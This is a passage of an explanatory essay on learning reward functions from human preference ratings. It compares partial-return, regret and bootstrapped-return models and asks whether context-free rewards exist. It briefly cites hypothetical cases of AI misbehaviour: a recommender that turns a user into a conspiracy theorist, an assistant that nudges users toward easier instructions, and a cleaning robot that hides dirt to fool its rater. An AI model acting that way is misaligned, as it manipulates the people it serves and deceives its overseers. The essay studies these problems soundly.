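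That is good evidence that raters don't need to be perfect, but weaker evidence about raters who keep making the same mistake, like the novice. The choice formula allows for occasional slips in both directions, which look like noise, but a shared misconception pushes the learned scores in one direction no matter how many choices engineers collect. The participants had also learned the rules and the value of everything on the map, and the researchers removed anyone who did poorly on a comprehension test.

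Even an expert may not judge by decisions alone. Suppose two drivers do everything right, but one hits a deer and the other gets home safely. Both have a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts an even split between the two clips, but many raters would surely choose the safe drive. Knox and colleagues (2023) accept that regret does not always describe human preferences, but maintain that it describes them better than partial return does, because people are rarely indifferent to how a segment starts, how it ends and how much luck was involved.

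## Third view: ratings add expected consequences to present worth

A rater who prefers the safe drive home to the collision with the deer is judging what happened, and not only how well the driver decided. Marklund and Van Roy's model allows for this. It starts with the partial return, as the first view does, and adds the reward that the rater expects to follow. The result is the bootstrapped return:

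bootstrapped return of A = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k + V(last state of A)

The choice formula is the same as before, except that bootstrapped returns replace partial returns. V is the rater's own forecast, which can be wrong, whereas the regret model uses the highest total reward the agent could actually achieve.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the role of beliefs with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. In a version with invented numbers, the robot stands in the second cell of a row of ten, the treasure is in the tenth, and each step earns a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step left, to the end of the row, and the other shows two steps right. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will tend to choose the step left, whatever they believe.

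A rater who thinks the left end is a dead end expects nine more steps after the first clip and six after the second. Her totals are −10 and −8, so she prefers the steps right. Another rater believes the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She expects one more step after the first clip and four after the second. Her totals are −2 and −6, so she prefers the step left, even though both raters want the same thing.

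Suppose the row does not in fact wrap around. The regret model assumes that raters know the layout, so it can account for the second rater's choice only with a large reward at the left end. An agent trained on that reward would go the wrong way. The bootstrapped model can instead account for her choice with a high V at the left end and correctly keep the reward on the treasure.

### A pair that separates the three models

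If the rater's forecasts are right and chance plays no part, regret and bootstrapped return differ only by the value of the starting state. Comparing segments with different starting states can show which one a rater is using. Suppose each step costs 1. Segment A starts 10 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps closer. Segment B starts 3 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps farther away.

| Model | Segment A | Segment B | Predicted choice |
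|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Even split |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | A, about 98% of the time |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 − 8 = −10 | −2 − 5 = −7 | B, about 95% of the time |

It isn't obvious which segment people would choose. Most would presumably pick A if asked which robot behaved better, but they might well pick B if asked which situation they would rather be in, because the robot in B is closer to finishing.

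The figure of −7 also depends on the rater expecting the robot in B to turn round at once. If she thinks it will take two more steps the wrong way first, she expects nine more steps in all, and B's total falls to −11. The bootstrapped model then favours A as well, so a preference for A would not rule that model out.

The evidence from real raters is thin. Knox and colleagues tested a close relative of the model, which adds the best achievable future reward to the partial return. They thought people might plausibly ignore the starting state, as this model does. But when they learned reward functions from their human data, the regret model produced good behaviour at least as often as this one at every amount of data they tried. This is only weak evidence against the third view, because the participants had learned the rules of the game and so were unlikely to have false beliefs about it. Such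 beliefs are the main reason for preferring the bootstrapped model. In their studies, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues always gave the two segments in a pair the same starting state, which removes the difference that the example above relies on. They leave the bootstrapped model to future work.

Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 experiments, in which some learned rewards came to reflect expected later reward. But those rewards were fitted to a program's choices, so they provide little evidence about people.

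### Why false beliefs need not spoil the reward

The case for the model is mostly theoretical. Marklund and Van Roy start from two axioms and prove what they call an Alignment Theorem.

The first axiom requires that a reward function can express the rater's preferences between entire futures, which the theory treats as endless, and between gambles over them. Roughly, she prefers the gamble with the higher expected total reward. More exactly, she compares the average reward per step in the long run and, if the averages are equal, what the agent gains or loses along the way.

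The second axiom connects segments to these futures. It requires the rater to have a picture of how the agent will act and how the world will respond, and to prefer one segment to another exactly when she prefers the futures she would expect to follow from it, given that picture. The picture can be false, but it must be the same for every segment. It must also imply that the effects of any segment eventually fade, which excludes a rater who thinks that one bad step could permanently disable the robot.

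The theorem has two parts. If both axioms hold, some reward function and value function together reproduce all of the rater's preferences between segments. Whenever a pair of functions does this, the reward function alone ranks entire futures as the rater would. Engineers can then discard the value function, along with any false beliefs it contains.

The rater's expectations about the future enter the total only through the segment's last state, so they cancel out when two segments end in the same state. Comparisons between such segments therefore determine the rewards, even though false beliefs can affect nearly every choice she makes. Once the rewards are known, the remaining comparisons determine her expectations.

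In the solution that Marklund and Van Roy construct for their proof, the rater's beliefs affect the reward function only by lowering every step's reward by the long-run average reward she expects. This is harmless when all futures are endless, because each loses the same amount per step. It could cause harm in a task that the agent can end, just as adding 2 to every step's reward in the earlier grid made the agent avoid the goal.

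A rater who judges only by partial return seems to break the second axiom, because she expects nothing after a segment. Marklund and Van Roy include her by adding an imaginary state where the reward is always 0 and treating her as someone who imagines the agent moving there when the segment ends.

### Fitting a reward and a forecast

To apply the model, engineers jointly fit two functions to the raters' choices. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the other function assigns one to each state. Both enter the choice formula through the bootstrapped return, and the loss is the same as in the 2017 method. The agent then trains on the reward function alone.

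In chess, the data can separate an event's present worth from its expected consequences. Raters score a clip highly if it ends just after a player captures the queen, because that player will probably win. They score it much lower if it continues until the player has lost the advantage. If raters valued the capture for its own sake, it would raise both scores. Since it raises only the first, the best fit gives a high V to positions with an extra queen and a reward near 0 to the capture.

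Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, with a reward of 1 for that corner and 0 for every other cell, and both expected it to make progress on 90% of its steps. The first rater knew that the walls were solid, while the second believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. For a robot in the bottom left corner, the first rater therefore believed the goal was eight moves away and expected it to arrive after about 8.9 steps. The second believed the goal was two moves away and expected it to arrive after about 2.2.

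The raters compared short random walks. To make the problem harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed pairs that ended in the same state. They recovered the same reward function from both raters' choices. They needed roughly 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1.

That is a lot of data for a small problem. The rewards depended only on the robot's position, so the method had to estimate just 25 rewards and 25 values, and it used about 300 choices for each. Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 human comparisons to teach a robot backflips. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an agent can behave well with an inaccurate reward function. But the simulated raters followed the choice formula exactly, which real people won't.

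Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first rater's value function by 2, 4 or 8. This follows from the choice formula. When two clips have equal forecasts, an extra reward of 1 raises a clip's probability of being chosen from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect. If the clip already leads by 8 because of its forecast, the same reward raises the probability only from 99.97% to 99.99%. The choices then show where the rater wants the robot to end up, but very little about the rewards on the way.

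Comparing only clips with the same last state made learning faster, especially when the forecasts were large. But the forecasts cancel out in these comparisons, so if engineers can arrange them, the simpler partial-return model would work too. The bootstrapped model is most useful when engineers can't arrange them, which is also when it needs the most data.

### Which method works for which raters

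Engineers don't know in advance how their raters judge, so they need to know what happens if they assume the wrong model. Marklund and Van Roy ask whether each method would recover a reward function that matches the rater's goals, given unlimited choices. A "no" means that the method can fail to recover one.

| What the rater judges by | Fitted with partial return | Fitted with regret | Fitted with bootstrapped return |
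|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

If the rater judges by partial return, the bootstrapped method works because it can set every forecast to 0. The regret method can fail even in a very small environment. Suppose that staying in a good state gives a reward of −0.01, leaving it for a bad state gives 0, and every step in the bad state gives −1. A rater who judges single steps by partial return slightly prefers leaving the good state. Under the regret method, this preference counts as evidence that leaving is the better decision, so the agent moves to the bad state.

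All three methods work if the rater judges by regret, her beliefs are true, and the agent knows how the world behaves. The partial-return and bootstrapped methods learn advantages instead of rewards, but exact advantages rank policies in the same order as the rewards do.

All three methods fail if the rater judges by regret and her beliefs are false. A rater who believes in the wrap-around thinks stepping into the left wall is an excellent decision. The learned reward then favours that step, and the agent walks into the wall. The bootstrapped method can't correct for this because its extra term depends only on where a segment ends, while regret also depends on where it starts.

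Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a second term for the starting state, which would let the model describe regret when outcomes don't depend on chance. But it would also make reward harder to separate from forecast. Suppose a reward function also added 1 for each step closer to the goal and subtracted 1 for each step further away. Over a whole segment, these rewards depend only on the first and last states, so the two extra terms could cancel them exactly. We could then no longer tell from the choices whether the rater values getting closer for its own sake.

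When the rater judges by bootstrapped return, only the bootstrapped method is reliable. Suppose one action has a reward of 0.5 but leads to a state with a forecast of −1, and a second action has a reward of 0 but leads to a state with a forecast of 1. The totals are −0.5 and 1, so the rater prefers the second action. If engineers show her enough pairs like this, the partial-return method will give the second action the higher reward. This is the conflation of means and ends that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later studied, and it can happen even if her forecasts are accurate.

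The table gives good reason to use the bootstrapped method when data are plentiful. When data are limited, the extra value function has a drawback that the table doesn't show.

### Forecasting the agent on the screen

Assmus and colleagues also add a forecast to the rewards in a segment, but they specify that the rater forecasts how much reward the agent will get if it keeps behaving as it does now.

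They place their model between partial return and regret because it counts the future but doesn't require the rater to know the best possible behaviour. She only has to know how this agent tends to behave, which she can learn by watching it. If the robot in the earlier example usually takes twice as many steps as it needs, the totals for segments A and B become −18 and −12, and the model still ranks B higher.

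The score is therefore a bootstrapped return with a particular kind of forecast. But Marklund and Van Roy estimate the forecast to remove it, whereas SP3O, Assmus and colleagues' algorithm, leaves it in and trains the policy directly on the judgements, so any false forecast stays in the training signal. SP3O produces no reward function that could represent intrinsic value.

In tests on three simulated robots, SP3O beat three competing methods at the longest time horizon with at least one of the segment lengths tried. The simulated rater's forecasts were unusually accurate, because each was the reward that the agent went on to earn in that run. The algorithm also received 50 simulated judgements of every pair. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs many judgements throughout training, which limits it to cases where feedback is easy to get. They also tested it on a language model,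 but a toxicity classifier scored each sentence by itself in that test, so the choices involved no forecast.

### Raters who disagree or change their minds

The guarantees for the bootstrapped model apply to one rater with fixed beliefs. In the grid simulation, Marklund and Van Roy fitted each rater's choices separately. If they had pooled the choices, no single value function could have described both raters, and some of their disagreement about walls might have ended up in the reward. Engineers who collect choices from many people would need a separate forecast for each person, or at least for each group with similar beliefs, which multiplies the data they need.

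A rater's beliefs can also change while she is rating. After watching the robot bump into a wall a few times, she may stop believing in the wrap-around, and her later choices will follow a different value function. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling raters as uncertain about the world and learning from what they watch.

They also assume that the rater sees everything that matters to her. If a cleaning robot pushes the dirt under a rug, a rater who sees only a tidy room will give the robot credit. Correcting for her forecasts will not fix this, because she is mistaken about the current state of the room.

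It is also unclear how well the method would work outside small grids. Marklund and Van Roy describe using neural networks for the reward and the forecast, but their simulation used a table with a separate entry for every state. A network has to estimate the reward and the forecast for states it has never seen, and it might attribute the wrong share of a score to each.

### Predicting values that nobody has expressed

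Separating goals from beliefs could also help an AI system predict what people want when nobody has rated the outcome. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had an occasion to show it, so an AI system could not learn this from his behaviour. Yet people easily make such predictions about each other. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. The cousin presumably cares about staying healthy, and a scorpion threatens health.

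De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. Statistical methods can solve it where there are many similar cases, as when Spotify predicts that someone will like a band they have never heard. These methods work less well for highly personal situations, and for an unprecedented catastrophe there are no similar cases to use. He proposes that a system should infer values from other values. Given that Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that vaccination helps, the system can predict that she will want the vaccine. It can also infer from her wish for the vaccine that she wants to avoid the flu.

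A single score for each outcome does not support these inferences. It can record that Miriam values both outcomes, but not that she values one because of the other. The bootstrapped model keeps part of this information, since it separates what a state is worth in itself from what the rater expects to follow. But V is still a single number, so it doesn't record which consequences she expects. If the rater who believes in the wrap-around learns that the walls are solid, her old value function becomes useless. To work out the new one, a system would need her reward function and a model of how she thinks the robot moves. De Font-Reaulx proposes representing such beliefs as a network of causes and effects, but the proposal is not yet a tested system.

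How much this would achieve depends on how many of people's values are instrumental. De Font-Reaulx thinks most of the apparent complexity of human values comes from working out what serves a smaller set of basic ones. If so, a system that learned the basic values could predict a great deal. But it could not predict a basic value it had never observed. For example, a person might hate the sight of even a harmless scorpion, and the system could not infer that from her concern for her health.

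A system that can tell goals from beliefs must also decide how to handle false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it has negligible effects on his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke. Under Marklund and Van Roy's method, the agent would in effect not help him, because it pursues the recovered reward using its own knowledge and ignores the rater's forecasts. That is surely right for the treasure hunt, where the rater only wants the robot to arrive quickly, but the smoker may object when the system stops buying him cigarettes.

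## Fourth view: worth depends on context, so no context-free reward lies behind the ratings

Marklund and Van Roy's method assumes that a stable set of rewards remains once engineers remove the smoker's false beliefs. The partial-return and regret models also assume that each step in a given state has one fixed reward. On the fourth view, such a reward may not exist, because a thing's worth depends on its context even when people want it for its own sake.

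### Ends whose worth depends on conditions

In 1903, the British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining that it exists completely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Miriam's injection fails this test because, with nothing else in the world, it would still sting but there would be no flu to prevent.

Moore warned against adding up the values found this way. He thought some things form "organic wholes", whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values. A beautiful object that nobody perceives has little value, and so does bare awareness, but the awareness of a beautiful object can be very good. Punishment was another of his examples. Wrongdoing and pain are both bad, but he thought a crime together with its painful punishment may be less bad than the crime alone.

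Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrongdoing is worth −10, the pain −3, and the two together −8. A reward function that sums rewards over steps would have to give the pain +2 after a crime and −3 otherwise. Moore would say that the pain is worth −3 in both cases and that the extra 5 belongs to the whole. But the reward function can include the extra 5 only if the state records the crime.

Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that philosophers had conflated two distinctions: whether we value a thing as an end or as a means, and whether it has its value in itself or gets it from something else. People can therefore value a thing as an end even though its worth depends on outside conditions. One of her examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which someone may want for its own sake but probably wouldn't want if it were useless for cooking.

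Shelly Kagan defended similar cases in 1998. The pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable as an end because of its history, whereas an identical pen without it is not. Moore's test misses this value because a pen existing alone would never have been used by Lincoln. Some philosophers reply that the valuable thing is the fact that Lincoln used the pen, which again moves the value to a larger whole.

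A rater who gives Lincoln's pen 10 and a replica 1 is reporting what each pen is worth to her as an end. She isn't predicting what either pen will lead to or judging anyone's decision, yet her ratings depend on context.

### The same outcome among different options

Experiments on learning suggest that people's sense of an outcome's worth also depends on what else they could have had. One explanation is range adaptation, in which people rescale each outcome by the best and worst outcomes in its context:

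scaled value = (outcome − worst) / (best − worst)

An outcome of 5 scores (5 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 1 when the options range from 1 to 5, but (5 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0 when they range from 5 to 9. If people remembered only the scaled values, engineers could not recover a fixed worth from their ratings, because a score of 1 could stand for an outcome of 5, 9 or 900.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose a different explanation. They suggest that reaching a goal is rewarding in itself, and that people who are choosing between options usually have the goal of getting the best one:

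experienced reward = ω × goal + (1 − ω) × outcome

Here goal is 1 if the person got the best available option and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight on reaching the goal. Suppose ω is 0.5 and someone's liking for vanilla, chocolate and pistachio ice cream is 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If the cart sells only vanilla and chocolate, ordering chocolate gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If she then learns that the cart also sells pistachio, the same chocolate gives only 0.3. Range adaptation also predicts a drop, from 1 to 0.5.

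Molinaro and Collins compared the two explanations on seven data sets or experimental designs. In each, people first learned the values of abstract symbols in fixed groups, then chose between symbols from different groups.

The largest data set covered 800 people, who learned which of two symbols gave a prize more often. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol gave the prize 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Later, people chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They picked the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time. The goal model best explained the choices of about 34% of the participants, and range adaptation best explained those of about 19%.

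In a data set of 60 people that included losses as well as gains, range adaptation did slightly better, by 52% to 45%. Another data set covered 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Participants tended to prefer symbols that usually avoided a loss over symbols that occasionally won something, even though the winning symbols were worth more. The goal model did somewhat better on this data set, by 50% to 39%.

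Molinaro and Collins had no access to the data for the fourth design, so they could only simulate the choices. The original participants chose the best symbol from a narrow range less often than the best from a wide range, although both have a value of 1 under range adaptation. They also chose a symbol worth about 50 points less often if it had been the middle option of three than if it had been the better of two, which absolute values can't explain. The goal model predicted both patterns.

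None of these experiments had been designed to separate the two explanations, so Molinaro and Collins ran a new one with 50 people. Participants learned two sets of three symbols, each worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. In one set, the middle symbol often appeared with the low one, so it was often the best choice. In the other, it often appeared with the high one. Both sets had the same range, so range adaptation predicts no preference between the middle symbols. But people chose the one that had often been the best choice 76% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, they estimated its value at about 56 on average, compared with 39 for the other middle symbol. The goal model best explained 83% of participants, against 9% for range adaptation.

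Participants might have treated each pair as a separate context, in which case range adaptation would predict the same preference. A control study with 50 people made this less likely by keeping the unavailable symbol and its outcome on the screen. The results were the same, both in this study and in a direct replication with 55 people.

There is strong evidence that context affects learned values. But if the goal model is right, the same evidence counts against the most extreme version of the fourth view, because the average weight on reaching the goal was only roughly one half in the data sets. About half the weight was therefore on the absolute outcome, which doesn't depend on the alternatives.

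### Values in how people divide up possibilities

Before engineers can fit a reward function, someone must decide which situations count as different states. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that the way a person divides up situations contains some of her values. In her example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she instead asked whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different meal.

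Aronowitz considers the reply that such divisions merely reflect what a person wants. She accepts this for a simple robot built to escape mazes, because its engineer can use the robot's rewards to work out the best way to divide up the maze. But people's divisions also come from their past, their culture and general habits of perception. For example, French speakers watching a video are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving object changes direction. Masha's division of food comes from values she has explicitly rejected.

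Another example is Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating does more to protect birds. The usual diagnosis is that he cares about birds but plans badly. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent and thinks he could resolve the conflict by changing either how he divides up the options or how much he cares.

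The usual diagnosis seems more convincing in Hamza's case, since he would presumably be annoyed to learn what he had overlooked. Aronowitz's argument also applies only to people with limited time and computing power, so it doesn't rule out fixed rewards for an ideal rater. Still, if real raters sort windows only by glazing, they will give coated and uncoated windows the same scores, and no reward model can learn from those scores that the coating matters.

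### People who change and systems with different roles

Even if engineers knew exactly what a person values today, her values might change by next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can cause such changes. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100.

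If engineers score each step by Bob's rating at the time, showing him conspiracy theories three times gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives 30. A system that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring every step by his initial ratings avoids that, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when engineers collected those ratings, the system will act to keep him one.

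Carroll and colleagues then give the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, engineers can't tell from the ratings alone which version of a person to listen to. The researchers also compare eight rules for combining a person's changing evaluations. All of them either risk undesirable influence or are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option.

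The right standard can also depend on the AI system's role. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people have different goals and obligations as parents and as workers. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Blunt criticism of a poem, for instance, might suit a writing tutor but not a system that comforts the bereaved, so a rater has to know the system's role to score the criticism correctly.

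Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Elsewhere, people may have no settled preference. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may not think either option is better, or that they are equally good. A reward function gives each option a single number, so either one option scores higher or the two score the same.

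### Putting the context into the state

Defenders of fixed rewards can reply that engineers decide what counts as a state. If the state records that a pen belonged to Lincoln, the reward function can give that pen 10 and a replica 1. It can also score pain that follows a crime differently from pain that doesn't. The context is then part of the outcome, and the reward for that outcome never changes. Reward models for chatbots already take some context into account, because they score a reply together with its prompt.

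Carroll and colleagues prove that this works for any rule that scores a person's whole history with a system. Their construction stores the complete history in the state, gives a reward of 0 at every step before the last, and then gives the history's score as the final reward. An ordinary, fixed reward function can therefore represent worth that depends on context. Moore could accept this result too, since the construction assigns the value to the whole history.

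On this reply, the reward generalises only where engineers have recorded the relevant context. Suppose they fit a reward model by regression to ratings of photographs, half showing Lincoln's pen, rated 10, and half showing an identical-looking replica, rated 1. The model can do no better than predict 5.5 for every photograph. It will then overvalue every pen by 4.5 in a shop that sells only replicas, and training it on more photographs won't help.

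Recording more context makes the model harder to train. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation produce 1,024 combinations. Engineers can use ratings from one combination to predict ratings in another only if they assume that some facts don't matter, or matter in the same way everywhere. If the context is the complete history, each history is a separate case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps she likes apples more, but a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else explains her behaviour equally well, without helping to predict what she will want tomorrow.

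An agent may also be able to change the context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward depends on the user's current instruction. If it maximises its total reward over many instructions, it has a reason to persuade the user to ask for easier things. Bob's case has the same problem. The most natural way to include his current outlook in the state is to score each step by his outlook at the time, and that rule led the system to convert him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest making outcomes under different sequences of instructions incomparable, so that the assistant has no reason to prefer one sequence to another. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

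Under this reply, fixed rewards therefore remain possible in principle but lose much of their appeal. De Font-Reaulx proposes learning a few basic rewards and reusing them in new situations, which remains possible only to the extent that worth depends on a few recognisable features of the context.

### When context only biases a rating

Engineers shouldn't record every piece of context that affects a rating, because some of it only causes mistakes. The two middle symbols in Molinaro and Collins's experiment both gave about 50 points, and participants would presumably have rated them equally if someone had told them so. A reward model whose inputs included which symbols had appeared together would preserve the mistake. Lincoln's pen is different, because an admirer who knows that only its history sets it apart will still value it more. One useful test is whether raters would still rate two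 things differently after learning what caused the difference.

The ice cream is a harder case. Disappointment at missing the pistachio may make eating the chocolate less worthwhile that afternoon, but it shouldn't lower the rating of chocolate for a day when the cart has no pistachio. If the goal model is right, people make this kind of mistake when they carry over the satisfaction of having chosen the best option to a choice where it no longer applies. The trainers who praised a formerly bad dog for a mediocre route may have been acting more sensibly, if they meant to encourage improvement.

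The wording of a question can change how much context matters. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which some participants occasionally rated how they felt about the options, while others estimated how many points the options would give. Context had less effect on the later choices of those who had estimated points. Some context effects therefore depend on what people attend to and aren't a fixed part of how they value things.

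In practice, reward models absorb both kinds of context. Carroll and colleagues note that current methods pick up moods, false beliefs and temporary cravings along with lasting preferences. Someone who refuses breakfast because she has just eaten probably hasn't changed her values, but a model trained on her refusal may treat it as a change in values. Separating the two requires assumptions about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that without such assumptions, the same behaviour could come from someone pursuing her preferences or from someone systematically acting against them.

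Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make mistakes because their time and attention are limited, and giving more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. This would help with snap judgements, such as the choices between video clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. It would help less in Bob's case, because he might think about it for a week and still want more conspiracy theories.

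## How to test what a trained reward model represents

Engineers usually check a reward model by holding back some of the ratings during training and counting how many the model predicts correctly. This can't show what the model's scores represent, because reward functions with quite different meanings can predict the same ratings.

Marklund and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a rater judges by bootstrapped return and compares pairs of single steps that start in the same state. Engineers assume that she judges by partial return and fit a reward function to her choices. The paper proves that, given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted function equals her value function plus a constant. It predicts held-out comparisons of this kind as well as any model could, but its score for each state measures the total reward she expects from there onwards, not the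 reward of the state itself.

### What ratings leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which reward functions still fit after unlimited data. If raters judge by partial return and make errors according to the usual formula, their choices between segments of every length determine the reward of every step that can occur. Choices between complete episodes leave more reward functions possible, because potential-based shaping doesn't affect them. This shaping assigns a number to each state, then adds to each step's reward the number of the state it reaches minus the number of the state it leaves.

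In chess, for example, engineers could assign 3 to every unfinished position in which the player is a queen ahead and 0 to every other position, then add each change in this number to the reward. Capturing the queen adds 3, and losing the lead or finishing the game subtracts 3, so the changes cancel over a complete game. The original and shaped reward functions therefore predict identical choices between complete games, although only the shaped one gives points for a capture. The best moves are the same under both, so the ambiguity doesn't harm a chess program, but engineers can't interpret the score for a capture as the capture's intrinsic value.

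These results assume that engineers know how raters judge. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It explains behaviour by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all of the person's biases. Knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation would not be enough to separate the two. Miriam may have got vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu and reasons well, because she wants to catch the flu and always reasons in exactly the wrong way, or because she wants nothing and acts from habit.

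Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the reasoning adds almost nothing to the program's length. An explanation on which Miriam values whatever she happens to do needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to include details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this last point but don't prove it.

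They conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about their goals or reasoning that can't be learned from observation. The preference models in earlier sections are assumptions of this kind. A useful test therefore has to add something the ratings don't contain, such as a game's true reward or control over what raters believe.

### Comparing scores with known rewards and values

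In a game or simulation, engineers often know the true reward and can calculate the value of each state. They can then fit a regression that predicts the learned score of each step:

score = a × reward + b × value of the state reached + c × value of the state left + constant

If the score represents intrinsic value, b and c should be zero. If it represents the reward plus everything expected to follow, a and b should be equal and c should be zero. If it represents an advantage, which also subtracts the value of the state the agent left, a and b should be equal and c should be their negative.

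In an invented example, a robot moves along a corridor of three cells, C, B and A, with the goal just beyond A. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +10, so the values of A, B and C are 9, 8 and 7. The robot can also get from B to A through a puddle, which reduces the reward by a further 3.

| Step (all numbers invented) | Reward | Value of the state left | Value of the state reached | Advantage | Learned score |
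|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | −1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 3.5 |
| B to A through the puddle | −4 | 8 | 9 | −3 | 0.5 |
| B to C | −1 | 8 | 7 | −2 | 2.5 |
| C to B | −1 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| A to B | −1 | 9 | 8 | −2 | 3 |

The numbers are simple enough that we can find the weights by comparing rows. The puddle lowers both the reward and the score by 3, so a is 1. Going from B to A instead of to C leads to a state worth 2 more and raises the score by 1, so b is 0.5. The last two steps have the same reward and end in the same cell but start from cells with different values. Their scores are equal, so c is 0.

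The learned score is therefore the reward plus half of what the robot can expect afterwards. Marklund and colleagues measure such mixtures by a degree of conflation, β. Up to a constant and a change of scale,

score = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

If the value of a step is its reward plus the value of the state it reaches, β is 0.5 in this example. For the first step, 0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3.5.

In real data, rewards often cluster, so states with a high reward also tend to have a high value, and the regression can't reliably separate the two. The values also depend on what the agent will do next. If raters expect clumsy behaviour and engineers calculate values for perfect behaviour, the estimate of b will be wrong.

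Even a clear weight on value doesn't prove that raters were thinking ahead, because Christiano and colleagues found that scores fitted to a program's choices can also anticipate later reward. Engineers therefore need a control. They can train the same network on the same clips, labeled by a program that judges only by partial return, and repeat the regression. If b is 0.2 with the program's choices and 0.5 with people's choices, the people probably account for the difference of 0.3, but not for the whole 0.5.

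### Changing what an outcome leads to

Engineers can also test a reward model without knowing the true reward by keeping an outcome the same and changing its consequences. Suppose they show two groups of raters the same clips of people getting vaccinated. They tell one group that the vaccine works and the other that it is a placebo, then train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. If the scores represent intrinsic value, both models should give the injection −1, as in the earlier example. If the scores include expected consequences, the model trained on the first group's ratings should give it about 5 and the other model −1.

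The two groups need separate models, or one model with an input that records what each rater was told. Without that input, a single model would average the two sets of ratings, as with the photographs of Lincoln's pen.

Engineers should also vary whether the vaccine works, independently of what they tell the raters. If the scores follow what raters were told, the scores depend on the raters' expectations. If the scores follow the vaccine's real effect even when raters were misinformed, the information must have come from the clips. Perhaps some clips run long enough to show people falling ill, and the network has learned to assign part of the penalty for illness to the earlier injection.

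Another variation tests whether the model scores an action's consequences or the quality of the decision. If engineers add the nasal spray to the available options, a score based on the injection's consequences should stay the same, while the injection's advantage should fall from 0 to −1.

Engineers could run a similar test on the choices of Marklund and Van Roy's two simulated raters, who had different beliefs about the walls. If a partial-return model gave different scores near the walls for each rater, its scores would reflect those beliefs.

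With real people, the test assumes that new information changes only what they expect. But someone who hears that the vaccine is a placebo may also mind the needle more, because the pain now seems pointless. The intrinsic value of the injection would then have changed too, and the test would wrongly count that as a change in expected consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann think no method can avoid assumptions of this kind.

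### Moving the model to a new environment

Scores that include expected consequences go out of date when those consequences change. Suppose someone locks the door between cell A and the goal and opens another door beyond C. The true rewards still describe what the robot should achieve, and a robot retrained on them will walk to the new door. The advantages in the table are still −2 for each step towards the new door and 0 for each step towards the locked one. This test requires retraining the robot in the new environment, because its old route would fail under any reward function.

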